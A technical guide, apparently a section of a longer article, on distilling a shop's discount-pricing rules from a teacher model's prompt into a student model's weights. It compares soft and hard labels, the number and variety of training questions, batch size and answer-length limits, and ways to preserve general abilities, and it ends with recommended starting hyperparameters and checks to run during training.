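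If a shop question involves four rules on average, each of the thirty rules appears in about 1,100 of the 8,192 questions. By comparison, the researchers at Aalto generated about 160 questions for each newspaper article. Asawa and colleagues' student model still mispriced most carts, so the main problem probably isn't too few examples of each rule. Combinations of rules and the teacher's mistakes seem more likely causes.

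New questions are generally safer than extra passes over the same ones. When Duan and colleagues trained on 20 examples for between 2 and 100 passes, more passes lowered accuracy outside the training domain. The Aalto researchers replaced ten passes over 30 questions per test question with one pass over 200. With general instructions mixed into both runs, the average score rose from 87.8 to 90.5 percent. They had also switched to a specialised question writer, but this had made little difference in a separate test.

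Some questions teach more than others. The Aalto group sorted training answers by the initial KL between teacher and student, divided them into fifths and trained a separate student on each:

| Initial KL of the training answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 62.9% |
| Second fifth | 72.0% |
| Third fifth | 75.9% |
| Fourth fifth | 78.1% |
| Highest fifth | 75.6% |

A shop could use a low initial KL to find carts that the discounts don't affect, but it shouldn't delete all of them, because some may almost qualify for a discount, such as a senior citizen's cart with a 40-dollar lamp.

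Batch size has received less attention. Large batches suit on-policy training because a chip can generate many answers at once, and averaging over them reduces sampling noise. With stored answers, small batches give more updates for the same amount of data. The batch sizes in the first table, which range from 4 to 128, mostly seem to reflect the available hardware.

The limit on answer length matters because a bill ends with the price, and cutting off a long answer removes the token that the student most needs to learn. Yu and colleagues sensibly double the limit from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens if it cuts off more than 5 percent of answers.

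### Protecting other abilities

In *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, distilling facts lowered the Llama model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 38.3 to 34.0 percent. Filling half of each batch with general instructions and training the student to match the original model's probabilities on them raised the score to 37.2 percent, and lowered the score on the new facts by only 0.6 points. Training on hard labels without these instructions left the model at 31.9 percent on MMLU-Pro.

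Stephan and colleagues found that training a student on counter-examples with soft labels made it follow its rule much less. Their counter-examples included near misses, while the general instructions were unrelated to the new facts. Soft labels may therefore work well for unrelated questions, with near misses tested separately.

### When hard labels are enough

In Thinking Machines' *Prompt Distillation*, the student trains on the teacher's written answers as hard labels. The example prompt is for classifying the language of a text with one of 13 codes, such as "fr" for French. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model is both teacher and student. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 406* applies the method to a prompt with 70 lines of classification rules.

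Hard labels suit this task because the answer is short. If the teacher puts almost all its probability on one code, its full distribution adds little information. Hard labels also work with a commercial model that returns text but no probabilities. Working out a bill takes many tokens, and the teacher may split its probability between alternatives at several of them, so soft labels add more information there. Tinker also supports soft labels, since Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.distillation* lists a configuration for off-policy training with soft targets.

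Soft labels need an extra pass through the teacher, but they can still save time. After an hour of training on the New York Times articles, the soft-label student had reached 87.8 percent and the hard-label student 78.1 percent, even though the hard-label student had almost seven times as many questions.

### A starting point for a few dozen rules

For a list like the shop's and a model with about 8 billion parameters, these settings seem a reasonable start:

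| Setting | Starting value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and learning rate | All at 10⁻⁵, or LoRA of rank 64 at 10⁻⁴ | Asawa and colleagues tested the former on the shop; the latter needs less memory |
| Loss | Forward KL on the teacher's answers | An untrained student rarely writes the rules itself |
| Tokens | Teacher's top 100 and a tail bucket | Little storage, and less bias |
| Temperature | 1 in the loss and for writing answers | A higher loss temperature doesn't suit top-k targets |
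| Rule questions | About 6,000, including near misses | Enough for each rule to appear hundreds of times |
| Unrelated questions | About 2,000, with the original model's probabilities | Protects other abilities |
| Batch and passes | 64 answers, two passes | About 250 updates |
| Warm-up | 25 updates | A tenth of the run |
| Longest answer | 1,024 tokens | Double it if more than 5 percent of answers reach the limit |

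The LoRA learning rate is the least certain value here because it is a compromise between Yu and colleagues' 5 × 10⁻⁶ and Thinking Machines' 10⁻³. It is the first setting to vary, for example by training at a third of the starting value and at three times it.

Once the student prices most carts correctly, a short on-policy run could follow, with a frozen teacher, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and 50 updates of 128 answers each. In similar work on mathematics by Thinking Machines, students score about 65 percent on a 2024 competition after 3,000 updates on the teacher's answers, and 76.7 percent after 200 on-policy updates that start from a saved model.

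### Checks during the run

Wang and colleagues test their students every 10 updates, with and without the rules in the prompt. For a run of 250 updates, testing every 25 should be enough. At each test, the shop could measure:

- the accuracy of prices on new carts without the rules
- the accuracy on the same carts with the rules in the prompt
- the accuracy on near misses, and on school exercises where no discount applies
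- the KL on new carts, both overall and at the tokens of the price
- the length of answers to unrelated questions

With 1,000 carts and an accuracy near 36 percent, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so small changes between tests mean little. The shop should choose the final checkpoint on one set of carts and report its accuracy on another.

If the learning rate is too high, the loss is likely to jump or swing around the end of warm-up, when the rate peaks. The student may also get worse at unrelated tasks while its prices are still improving. Cutting the rate to a third should reduce both problems. If answers to unrelated questions stay just as short at the lower rate, the student has more likely copied a habit that the rules produce in the teacher.

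With too few distinct questions, the training loss drops suddenly at the start of the second pass, when the answers start repeating, while the KL on new carts stops falling or rises. The student may price a training cart correctly but fail when the jacket costs 65 dollars instead of 60.

To find out whether more questions would help, the shop can train one student on 4,096 questions for four passes and another on 8,192 for two, which gives both the same amount of training (256 updates). If the student with more questions does clearly better, writing even more questions is worth the effort. If the two do equally well and both make many mistakes, the shop should check the teacher's prices first.
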